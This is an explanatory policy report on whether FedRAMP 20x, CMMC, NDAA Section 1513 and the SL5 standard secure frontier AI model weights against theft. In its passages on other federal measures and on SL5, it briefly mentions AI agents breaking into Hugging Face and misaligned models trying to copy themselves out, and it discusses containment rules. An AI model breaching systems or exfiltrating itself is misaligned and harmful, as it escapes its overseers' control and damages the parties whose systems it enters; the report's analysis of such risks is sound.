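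FedRAMP narrowed the rule to focus reports on incidents that threaten agencies' data and to move news of ordinary outages to public status pages. Security staff who receive fewer reports may pay more attention to each one. The deadlines for the reports still required also depend on the provider's class. For the three most serious ratings, a Class D provider has 15 minutes to send its first report, a Class C provider an hour and a Class B provider six hours. A provider that does not promptly rate an incident must treat it as the most serious kind.

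The new test becomes mandatory for existing certifications on January 1, 2027, with a grace period. It does not replace duties under other laws or agreements, and FedRAMP renamed these events "FedRAMP reportable incidents" to make that clear.

### Fresher evidence and fewer people to read it

The main advantage of 20x is that its evidence is more recent. If a firewall error appears at a random time, checks every three days will find it after a day and a half on average. Monthly checks would take about 15 days to find it, and an annual assessment about six months. Applicants must also submit packages they have checked within the previous seven days, whereas the older route let providers leave their packages unmaintained for up to a year.

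The indicators also address some weaknesses that the older controls handled poorly. One in FedRAMP's *Service Configuration* (2026) requires providers to automate the regular replacement of digital keys. Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand, then stopped. The indicator might not have prevented the 2023 intrusion, since the stolen key was probably outside the assessment scope, but it is the right requirement for the keys that protect a developer's weights.

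FedRAMP concluded from its first pilot that the indicators could show a service's security "in near real time" and improve confidence in it. OpenAI wrote that 20x "did not require choosing between speed and rigor". Both organizations have an interest in the program's success, and neither statement is evidence that 20x services have fewer breaches.

FedRAMP acknowledged that the pace of 20x had at times felt "overwhelmingly fast" to many people, especially in government. OpenAI went from the priority list to its first certification in just over four months, including the shutdown, while older authorizations often took more than a year. AI companies were also offering agencies very cheap access at the time, which several of FedScoop's sources saw as an attempt to hurry internal approvals.

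But much of the time saved under 20x comes from cutting the search for a sponsor and the wait in a queue, neither of which made a service more secure. The nearly five-year review of GCC High also showed that a slow process can end in a bad approval.

A more serious weakness is that providers design their own checks. FedRAMP said packages in the first pilot ranged from "extremely high quality implementations to those that are terribly confusing". A provider could write a check that it knows will pass, such as a test transfer to a destination that any firewall would block. Providers also judge how dangerous their own flaws are. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgments about whether attackers could exploit a flaw will count against a provider's certification, but someone has to discover those misjudgments first.

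FedRAMP may not have enough people to do that. It finished reviewing only 13 of the 26 packages during the first pilot phase, which it attributed to unexpected demand. It has about two dozen staff left after its budget cut. If each review took as much time as the first one of GCC High, they could complete only about 90 a year, and nearly 100 products are now in the 20x process.

Most reviews should take less time than that, and software can process results from automated checks much faster than a person can read a long security plan. But the software may only record that a check passed. A reviewer with enough time could notice that a developer had approved so many destinations that someone could send the model weights out through almost any of them.

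## CMMC: certifying a contractor's own network

FedRAMP certifies products, so neither of its routes covers most of the internal network an AI developer's staff use. The Defense Department (DoD) designed CMMC to cover the parts of a contractor's own network that hold government information, whatever the contractor sells.

CMMC therefore looks more promising as evidence that model weights are protected, because an assessor might examine the same logins and computers that researchers use. But a contractor can confine the assessment to a small, separate part of its network. The department also suspended its requirement for outside assessments in July 2026, four months before they were due to become routine.

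### Who has to comply

eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the legal text, applies to contractors and subcontractors that handle federal contract information (FCI) or controlled unclassified information (CUI). FCI is non-public information that the government provides, or that a company generates for it, under a contract. CUI is also unclassified but more sensitive. The rule covers a company's systems if they hold either kind of information, protect systems that hold CUI, or are not isolated from those systems.

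Contracts exclusively for commercial off-the-shelf items are exempt. A developer that sold the department only its standard products might therefore avoid CMMC, though an online AI service may not count as an off-the-shelf item.

A developer also doesn't need CMMC just because a defense contractor uses its product. If an aircraft-parts maker puts CUI into a cloud chatbot, the parts maker needs CMMC for its own network, and the chatbot has to meet FedRAMP requirements.

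### Three levels and a score

CMMC has three levels, which GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes as follows:

| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor under the full scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 basic ones from federal purchasing rules | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 from NIST SP 800-171 | The company or an outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | CUI for critical programs or high-value assets | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Government staff, every three years |

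NIST derived SP 800-171 from its Moderate baseline by keeping the requirements that concern confidentiality, a focus that suits model weights. At Level 2, companies need an outside assessor if their CUI is defense-related, such as controlled technical information. At every level, a senior official must affirm each year that the company still complies.

A Level 2 score starts at 110, and the assessor subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. A company that met no requirements would score −203. A company that scores at least 88 can receive conditional status and 180 days to meet the remaining requirements, but with few exceptions it may postpone only one-point requirements.

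For example, a company that missed one five-point requirement and four one-point requirements would score 101 but still fail, because it cannot postpone the five-point requirement. Contracting officers may not award a contract that requires a CMMC level to a company without a passing result, according to the Federal Register (2024).

### The phase that did not begin

The department planned to introduce the scheme in four phases:

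| Phase | Planned start | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessments at Level 2 |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessments at Level 3 |
| 4 | November 2028 | All applicable contracts |

Only Phase 1 of CMMC has begun. On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" for the suspension.

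Under DoD's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, program managers can no longer require more than self-assessments, and they must remove requirements for higher assessments from open solicitations. A September 3 order to contracting officers made this binding and harder to reverse, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). The CMMC regulation is still in force, according to *CMMC Updates* from NCMBC, a North Carolina business support group, but the department has stopped using its power to demand the higher assessments.

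A task force was due to report on the scheme's future in September, and the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had committed to publishing the report (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*, 2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) made the task force's ideas public in late October. According to *CMMC Pause*, a summary by the security vendor Hive Systems, the ideas included a narrower restart of Phase 2, but the department had not approved any of them.

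The case for the suspension rests on costs to small companies. MeriTalk reported that the Small Business Administration estimated $593,800 per certification for those that need an outside assessment. The Pentagon's own estimate was about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 would go to the assessor. Much of the gap arises because the Pentagon left out the cost of meeting the NIST requirements, which contractors with CUI have had to meet since 2017. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* argues that some critics confuse that cost with the cost of certification.

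This is a weak argument for exempting a frontier AI developer from an outside assessment. Even the higher estimate is less than 1% of what training GPT-4 reportedly cost. But the suspension applies to companies of all sizes, so a developer that could easily afford an assessment doesn't need one to win a contract.

Self-assessment has a poor record. In 2022 the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found that all ten violated the NIST standards, according to CSIS. The department still carries out some assessments itself, but most current CMMC statuses are companies' own statements about their security. Davies was right to say, in defense of the review, that "compliance doesn't equal security", but a company's unchecked claim of compliance is even weaker evidence than verified compliance.

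### A developer with a walled-off enclave

Suppose an AI developer wins a contract to help the Navy plan ship repairs, and the Navy sends it maintenance records marked as CUI. The developer stores the records in an enclave, a group of servers behind its own firewall, and runs a copy of its model there. It keeps all its other weights on a research cluster. The table applies the categories in DoD's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024).

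| System | Category | What a Level 2 assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave servers, including those running the model | CUI asset | All 110 requirements |
| Login and monitoring systems that protect the enclave | Security protection asset | The requirements relevant to their role |
| Laptops that could hold the records but may not under company policy | Contractor risk managed asset | The company's written plan, plus a limited check if it raises questions |
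| Laptops that only display the enclave's screen | Out of scope | Nothing |
| Research cluster | Out of scope | Nothing |

The cluster is out of scope only if it is properly separated from the enclave and does nothing to protect the enclave. A firewall that prevents data from passing between them is enough separation. The developer should be ready to justify its claim that the cluster can't hold CUI, but it doesn't have to document the cluster.

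The assessment's narrow scope is deliberate. NIST's guidance lets a company isolate its controlled unclassified information (CUI) so that it need not raise its security "to a level beyond that which it requires" for its own purposes. This makes sense for a machine shop that receives a few sensitive drawings. But if an AI developer isolates its CUI, the assessor examines the servers holding records such as repair data and not the cluster holding model weights, which may be worth far more to a foreign government.

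The assessment might still provide some evidence about the cluster if both environments used the same login system, though this argument has the same weakness as it did for ChatGPT's FedRAMP certification. A developer that wants a small, cheap assessment also has a reason to give the enclave its own login system.

Controls that protect the records also protect the copy of the model inside the enclave, but if the research cluster holds an identical copy, a thief can target that one instead.

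### If the weights were fine-tuned on the records

The answer becomes less clear if the developer fine-tunes its model on the Navy's records:

1. The machines that do the training read the records, so they process CUI and are in scope. If the developer used its research cluster for this, the cluster would be in scope too.
2. Training produces a new weight file. As long as the file stays in the enclave, its status makes little difference, because the assessor already examines those servers.
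3. An engineer then wants to copy the file to the research cluster to compare it with other models. If the file is CUI, the cluster would now be storing CUI and would have to meet all 110 requirements. If it is not, the cluster stays out of scope.

The definition of CUI and the scoping categories do not mention model weights. The definition, which GAO reproduces, covers information that a company creates or holds for the government, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard it. It excludes information in a company's own systems that neither came from the government nor was created for it. A developer's general-purpose weights are therefore excluded, but the tuned file comes partly from Navy records and exists because of a Navy contract.

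The best reason to treat the file as CUI is that models can memorize passages from their training data, so a thief might be able to recover a protected record. But a short round of training may leave nothing recoverable, and a list of numbers does not obviously belong to any existing CUI category. A cautious developer would keep the file in the enclave and ask the Navy to settle its status in the contract. If the Navy decided that the file isn't CUI, it would probably still be FCI, since the developer made it for the government and didn't intend to publish it. Level 1's 15 requirements would then apply wherever the file went.

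Two common techniques make the question harder. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file that works alongside the original weights. The add-on might then be CUI while the much larger original is not. A developer could also train a second model on the tuned model's answers, and the definitions don't establish whether or when that second model would stop counting as the Navy's information.

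These gaps are part of a wider problem, because contractors often struggle to tell whether even an ordinary document counts as CUI. According to Hive Systems, the task force's ideas include better marking and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Congress has separately passed a law, Section 1513, that would extend the scheme to model weights directly.

### Level 3 and state-backed attackers

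Level 3 is the part of CMMC most relevant to the theft of frontier weights. Its added requirements come from SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to counter advanced persistent threats because its ordinary baselines do not address them. Government employees from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) assess the company, so it doesn't choose or pay its assessor.

The department selected 24 of the 35 requirements in SP 800-172. Several fill gaps in the High baseline or go beyond it:

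- Staff must hunt for intruders who have evaded existing defenses.
- A security operations center must operate around the clock, though some of its staff may be remote or on call.
- The company must conduct penetration tests at least once a year.
- It must use physical or logical isolation within its systems.

But the department left out the first requirement in SP 800-172, two-person authorization for critical or sensitive operations. This omission is as serious for weights as the same gap in the High baseline. Level 3 also doesn't limit how fast data can leave a network.

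A company must hold a final Level 2 certification from an outside firm before it can start a Level 3 assessment. At Level 3, DoD's *CMMC Assessment Scope* counts systems that could hold CUI as CUI assets, even if they aren't meant to hold it. In the Navy example, the laptops restricted only by company policy would get a full Level 3 assessment instead of the paperwork review they get at Level 2. Assessors would also do a limited check of the Level 2 requirements, and they may test any of them on any system in scope.

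Even at Level 3, the research cluster would be out of scope if the developer had separated it properly. Level 3 thus requires better defenses against capable states, but not where most of the developer's weights are. Like FedRAMP's classes, it has no fixed equivalent on RAND's scale.

For now the question is largely theoretical. Program managers may not require Level 3 during the suspension, and the only assessments that go ahead may be those already scheduled, according to the law firm Taft's client note *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program*.

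### The private assessors

At Level 2, the outside assessor is a private firm that the contractor pays, as with FedRAMP. A single accreditation body, The Cyber AB, authorizes and accredits these firms under a no-cost contract with the department. Like FedRAMP's assessors, the firms must meet ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. Government staff from DIBCAC also assess the security of each firm's own systems before it can join the program, so the department has some direct knowledge of the firms it relies on.

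CMMC's conflict-of-interest rules are somewhat stricter than FedRAMP's, though neither set changes who pays the assessor. Assessors may not take part in assessing a company they helped prepare for any CMMC assessment in the previous three years. FedRAMP's equivalent ban lasts two years and applies to one service at a time.

In January 2025 the department's inspector general reported that officials had not effectively carried out the process for authorizing assessment firms, which raised the risk that some had qualified without meeting every requirement. An outsider therefore can't assume that the government had checked the firms thoroughly, though the finding doesn't show that they did poor work.

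There were also too few assessment firms. By late 2025 the scheme had 92 approved firms and 633 certified assessors, according to CSIS. The department has about 200,000 contractors. If only a tenth of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 72 a year. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that experts believed the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors.

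GAO found that the department had not assessed or documented how it would handle a shortage. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme's purpose of verifying companies' claims. A shortage may also lead firms to rush, particularly on large, complicated networks like an AI developer's.

The suspension relieves this pressure but may make the shortage worse later, because firms have little reason to train assessors for assessments that may never be required. The Cyber AB told the department that it supported reforms to reduce unnecessary costs and "inconsistent conformity interpretations". Because the Cyber AB depends on the scheme's survival, its admission that assessors interpret the requirements inconsistently is more credible than its defense of a private, market-based system.

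### What false statements have cost

The main penalty for a false self-assessment comes from the False Claims Act. Three recent settlements concerned contractors' cybersecurity:

| Organization | Settlement |
|---|---|
| MORSE Corp | $4.6 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 |
| Logzone | About $500,000 |

MORSE had reported a score of 104 under the same 110-point method, but its own consultant later put the true score at −142. According to Washington Technology, Logzone reported a nearly perfect score that a Defense Department audit found wildly inaccurate.

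In the Georgia Tech case, the government alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" environment, not for a real system that would handle defense information. Even a correctly calculated score is not evidence that such information is protected if its scope excludes the systems that handle it.

Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* says companies in these cases were liable for the false certification, whether or not anyone had breached their systems. Taft warns that inaccurate scores submitted during the suspension can still lead to claims. This gives a self-assessment more weight than an ordinary corporate promise. Even so, $500,000 is a small sum for a large AI developer, and the government has to discover the false score first.

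Marketing claims about FedRAMP seldom carry the same risk. A contractor enters its CMMC score in a government database, one of its senior officials affirms it, and the contract may depend on it. A web page suggesting that FedRAMP has approved a model itself is usually advertising, unless an agency relied on it when paying for the product.

The penalty also applies only to what a company has told the government. In the Navy example, the developer would report a score for its enclave. That score could be truthful even if 600 researchers could download weights from the cluster outside the enclave, and the developer would then not be liable under the False Claims Act.

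### Whether frontier developers hold a certification

The public can't easily find out which AI developers have a CMMC status. The official record is in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a government database that outsiders can't search, so the public usually depends on companies to announce their results. A company that passes an outside or government assessment receives a certificate it can show to others, but a self-assessment doesn't produce one.

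Anthropic has come close to announcing a CMMC status with its letter for Claude Enterprise on SP 800-171, the source of CMMC Level 2's requirements. The company acknowledges that the letter is not a CMMC certification. OpenAI's published accreditations for its products are FedRAMP certifications and defense impact levels, not CMMC statuses.

If a developer does announce a certification, its scope will matter more than its level. A large company could obtain one for a subsidiary that handles its government sales, or for an enclave of a few dozen servers, and advertise it under the company's name. The certification would be evidence of weight security only if the assessed systems included the machines where researchers keep the weights.

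## Section 1513: a US law that extends defense certification to model weights

An AI developer can keep its research cluster out of a CMMC assessment by storing the government's information elsewhere. In December 2025, Congress directed the Defense Department to write rules that might make this separation insufficient. The directive, Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 (the annual defense policy law), explicitly covers model weights and calls for security proportionate to the harm their theft could cause.

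Companies have no new duties under Section 1513 yet. The department must first write a security framework and then a contract rule that makes the framework binding. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of either.

### Which technology and which companies

The law covers any AI system that the department acquires and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), these components include source code, training data, details of training methods, software for testing whether the system is trustworthy, and "numerical parameters (including model weights)".

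This scope covers a model's weights wherever they are stored, whereas FedRAMP and CMMC cover systems that handle the government's data. In the earlier Navy example, it would cover both the copy in the enclave and the copy on the research cluster, because both are weights of a system the Navy acquired and the definition has no exception for the copy the Navy never uses.

The department could still interpret the law more narrowly. The framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department "from the use of such technologies", so officials might decide that it covers only the copies serving the military. But the law also requires security proportional to the "national security or foreign policy risks" of someone stealing the technology or tampering with it. A thief who stole the research copy would have the same model, so the wider interpretation fits that requirement better.

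A covered entity is a company that has "a contract or other agreement" with the department and develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology under that agreement. This includes cloud hosts as well as developers, but it might not include a developer that reaches the military only through a host. For example, if the department used a developer's model on Amazon Bedrock under a contract with Amazon, Amazon would be a covered entity. The developer might have no agreement of its own with the department, even though it would probably hold most copies of the weights. The department could close this gap by making contractors pass the requirements on to their suppliers, but the law doesn't direct it to do so.

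### How strict the top tier would be

Congress required a risk-based framework that gives priority to the most capable AI systems, which attackers are likely to want most. It did not number the tiers or say how many there should be. A small model that predicts when truck tires will wear out might need only ordinary safeguards, while a frontier model that can find flaws in software would belong in the top tier.

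Contractors in the top tier would have to provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are government systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons, military command and classified information.

That standard is stricter than anything FedRAMP requires of a commercial product, but it is imprecise because national security systems range from unclassified ones at IL5 to secret ones at IL6. A developer could probably meet a standard modeled on IL5 with few changes to its staff. One modeled on IL6 would be far more disruptive because it would require security clearances, which the government generally grants only to US citizens, and many AI researchers are not citizens.

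Officials must build on existing material where feasible, including NIST's 800 series and CMMC. This would save time, but NIST's High baseline and CMMC Level 3 both lack two-person approval, among other gaps. The department could fill these gaps with controls from sets written for AI, such as the proposed SL5 standard or NIST's AI overlays.

### From a framework to a contract

The framework would become binding in stages:

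1. The department writes the framework in consultation with industry and academia. It must include timelines, resource needs and ways to measure progress.
2. It amends the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the military's additions to federal purchasing rules, or takes "other similar action".
3. Contracting officers put the new requirements into contracts.
4. Each contractor adopts the practices that apply to its work.

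The department has to tailor the requirements to what each company does. A cloud host that only stores a model might have to control its administrators and guard its buildings. The company that trained the model might also have to limit which researchers can download it.

The law requires contractors to implement the practices, but it doesn't require an outside assessment. The department has suspended its own requirement for outside CMMC assessments. If it extended CMMC without restoring that requirement, developers would assess their own compliance.

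The department must also weigh the security benefits of the rules against how much they would slow AI development. This could lead to better rules, such as one that requires two-person approval only for exports of weights. But officials could also use the provision to justify weak requirements, since the law doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable.

There is some reason to expect the Defense Department to put speed ahead of security. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast Section 1513 with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026, in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They suggest that Congress may have to keep pressing the department to take security seriously.

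### What the department has produced

The only deadline in Section 1513 was for a progress report to the congressional defense committees, due on June 16, 2026, 180 days after the law took effect. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, later noted that the date had passed. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published the report, a framework or a proposed contract rule. The law does not require publication, so the department may have reported to the committees privately.

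Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rule, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The firm added that CMMC itself began with a provision in the defense law for fiscal year 2020. That law dates from December 2019, and CMMC's first phase began almost six years later, in November 2025. At the same pace, rules under Section 1513 would arrive in late 2031.

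The department could move faster this time because it already has a scheme to extend, CMMC. However, CMMC is under review, and in September officials were still working through contractors' comments on how to change it (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

Section 1512 of the same law requires a security policy for the AI systems that the department uses. Section 6601 is more relevant to model weights. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. The guidance could help any developer, including one with no defense contract, but following it would be voluntary.

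### Four sets of weights

The table applies the law's definitions to four sets of weights, on the assumption that the department has issued its contract rule.

| Weights | Covered technology? | Would the developer have to protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| A model the department buys | Yes | Yes, if the developer has its own agreement with the department |
| The base model behind it | Probably | Yes, if the same company made both |
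| An unreleased internal model | Usually not | Usually not |
| A model from a developer that doesn't sell to the department | No | No |

**The model the department buys** is the simplest case. The department often pays for online access without receiving the weights, but that probably still counts as acquiring the system, because federal purchasing generally includes services and the law expressly covers companies that host AI.

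**The base model** can fall under the law when a developer adapts a general model for military use. Suppose the department buys a model that was fine-tuned from a developer's commercial model to analyze satellite images. The commercial model's weights are then a component "involved in the development" of the product. The law's list of components is a set of examples, so the base weights don't have to match one of them exactly, even though a contractor could argue that the parameters "of the trained" system means only those of the final version.

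The answer changes if the base model comes from another company. A small contractor might fine-tune one of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. The contractor's sale would not make Meta a covered entity, and public weights don't need protection from theft. The gap in coverage would be more serious if the base model were secret and its developer had only licensed it to the contractor.

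**An unreleased internal model** is normally outside the law because the department hasn't acquired it. But it might count as an associated component if the developer used it to write training examples for the product it sold to the department, or to test that product's trustworthiness. The law would also cover a new model before its release if the department paid a company to develop it.

The contract rule also would not protect the weights until the department buys the model, which may be months after the developer finishes it. A thief would gain the biggest head start by stealing the weights during those months.

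**A developer that does not sell to the department** has no duty at all, however capable its models are.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic shows how a leading developer can end up in that last group. In 2025, the department awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic and three other companies. Anthropic and the department then fell out over military use of Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that the department would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

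The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

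In May the department signed agreements to use AI from eight companies on its classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, but not Anthropic.

A contract rule under Section 1513 could therefore apply to OpenAI and Google but not to Anthropic, if Anthropic had no agreement with the department by then. Claude's weights would be just as valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Amazon and Google also hold copies of Claude for other customers, and the rule wouldn't cover those copies either if the department had not acquired Claude.

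The government made the designation because it was worried about what Anthropic could do to a model that the military relied on. It was not worried about theft, and it did not find that Anthropic protects its weights poorly. But by ending the relationship, the department would also lose its main way to require Anthropic to guard its weights.

### Other federal measures in 2026

The White House, GSA and members of Congress all addressed AI contractors' security in 2026, but most of their measures do little to protect model weights.

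| Measure | Status | What it provides on securing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2 | A general policy against theft of intellectual property |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Signed June 5 | Voluntary security help for AI companies |
| GSA's AI contract clause | Effective October 19 | Protection for government data, not for weights as such |
| House amendment on insider threats | Proposed in June | Voluntary guidance for defense AI contractors |
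| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Proposed in the Senate by October | Reports on access to weights, and notice of theft within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Awaiting committee action in August | Nothing specific in the August proposal, which concerned containment |

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), commits the administration to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries but does not mention weights. It also provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. That access would be subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, but developers would not have to improve their own security.

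The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) doesn't mention weights either, but it offers more practical help. It gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" for securing advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about attackers, vetting staff, testing defenses and improving security at data centers. A company doesn't need a defense contract to take part, so in principle the partnerships could include developers that Section 1513 doesn't cover.

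The memorandum could also make weights harder to protect. It calls for contract terms or other measures to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or substantially alter an AI system the military depends on. One way to do this would be to put a copy of the model on government machines beyond the developer's control. That would give thieves another copy to target, even if the government guarded it very well.

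GSA's clause began as a draft in early 2026 and is now final. It applies when agencies buy chatbots and similar AI tools and is meant to safeguard government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contractors must report material violations within 72 hours. The clause exempts some open models from requirements about foreign control. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the exemption covers models whose developers publish their code and data as well as their weights, but not those whose developers publish only weights.

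The Senate bill would do the most to protect model weights. Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand wrote it for companies with defense AI deals worth at least $100 million. According to Vincent, they would have to tell the department about their security measures, who has access to their weights, and any unauthorized access or sabotage. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it.

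This would cover research copies, which FedRAMP's incident rules do not, and give the department information that no accreditation now provides. But its security guidance would be voluntary, so a company could report that 600 people had access to its weights without having to reduce the number. It would also not apply to developers without a large enough defense contract.

Representative Ronny Jackson offered a weaker measure as an amendment to the next defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the department issue guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting spies at AI contractors, but contractors would not have to adopt any of it.

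In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add provisions on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment aims to stop a model from acting outside the environment its developer has set for it. Some network limits used for containment would also hinder a thief, but containment rules would not necessarily restrict which employees can copy the weights.

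### Whether to use purchasing power

The best argument for working through contracts is that the government can already do it, without mandatory licensing or a general security law. The executive order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models, and Congress had not passed general security rules for frontier developers when the Senate bill appeared. In *Harden It or Ship It?*, the law firm Ward & Berry expects new AI security duties to reach contractors mainly through familiar schemes such as CMMC and NIST's controls.

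Requirements in defense contracts could also improve security elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocated for Section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the law will encourage vendors to build security into their products from the start. Crowell & Moring suggests that defense rules may become de facto standards for the wider industry. This is plausible for weights because developers store many models on the same machines. A company that limited exports from its research cluster to satisfy the department would also protect unreleased models that the contract didn't cover.

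Contractors have had no draft under Section 1513 to criticize, but their comments on GSA's clause suggest that they would object mainly to cost and complexity. The trade association PSC (2026) asked for a phased timeline and lighter compliance burdens. It also said that the duties contractors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. This last objection is reasonable, because a company that publishes its weights may not know which contractors use them.

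According to Will, Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That principle makes sense for a clause about government data, and GSA moved toward it by having contractors pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle such data. But it would defeat the purpose of Section 1513, because the weights a thief wants most may be on machines that hold no government data.

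As with CMMC, the cost objection is much stronger for small suppliers than for a frontier developer. Many small suppliers already struggle with the existing standards. The department could spare them by reserving the strict requirements for the most capable models, as the law intends.

Delay is a more serious objection, because the requirements would slow developers' researchers and the military wants new models quickly. Delay also limits how much the department can demand, since even a $200 million contract is small compared with what the largest developers earn from commercial customers. If the requirements were too burdensome, a developer could stop selling to the department, which would then lose access to the model and any say in how the company protects its weights.

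## The SL5 standard and NIST's AI overlays: rewriting the control catalog for weights

Any security framework the Defense Department writes under Section 1513 would need controls against the theft of model weights. NIST's baselines omit several of the most relevant ones, but an organization can adapt NIST's catalog with an overlay, a documented set of additions and changes for a particular kind of system. Two groups are writing overlays for AI. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project named after the top level of RAND's scale, published its first version in March 2026. NIST has worked on its own series since 2025, but its project page listed no complete draft in late October 2026.

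An accreditation needs a list of controls, someone who can check them, and someone with the authority to refuse approval. The SL5 and NIST projects have so far concentrated on the list.

### Who wrote the SL5 standard, and for what threat

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the project's aim as enabling US developers to reach SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank contributors including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. Being listed does not imply endorsement or commit either company to adopting the standard.

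The SL5 standard plans for a state attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research. This attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the theft. The standard also counts misaligned AI models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific defenses against that for later versions.

The Task Force chose the overlay format because high-security organizations already use SP 800-53 and could adopt an overlay easily, and because an overlay shows only what SL5 changes. A drawback is that the format also carries over many of the catalog's blanks, and each developer sets its own value where the Task Force gives none.

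The SL5 standard is written mainly for a developer whose models can almost do AI research by themselves. Such models might be worth more to the company if it uses them internally than if it sells access to them, so the standard is for development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. As written, a developer could not serve ChatGPT or Claude to the public from that network. It would have to keep another copy of the weights elsewhere for customers, and a thief could try to steal that copy. The developer also decides which models are capable enough to need SL5 protection.

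The first version of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The web edition has 43 controls in 10 families, and about half of them are outside NIST's High baseline. The table compares four of the most important controls, and the facility rules, with the control lists that developers and their hosts use now.

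| SL5 measure | Control | NIST's High baseline | FedRAMP's Class D list (Rev5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | SC-7(21) | Included, but the organization chooses what to isolate | Same |
| Cap on outbound bandwidth | SC-7(10) | Not included | Included, without a cap |
| Two-person approval | AC-3(2) | Not included | Not included |
| Repeated staff screening | PS-3 | Included, but the organization sets the conditions | Included, with extra criteria |
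| Construction to intelligence standards | No equivalent | Not included | Not included |

### The weight enclave and its chips

Under the High baseline's version of SC-7(21), the developer chooses which components to isolate, so it could comply by isolating its payroll server from the rest of its system. Thiergart and colleagues instead specify "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. These systems include the machines used to train the models, run them, and study their internal workings.

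Each enclave must be in a single building, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside. On an ordinary research cluster, a researcher studying why a model gives a strange answer might open an interactive coding session, load the weights and try things for an afternoon. The standard bans interactive coding in the enclave, so the researcher would write the code outside, get it tested and signed, send it in and wait for the results. Experiments that don't need the weights can run in confined environments on the wider SL5 network, where the rules allow quicker work.

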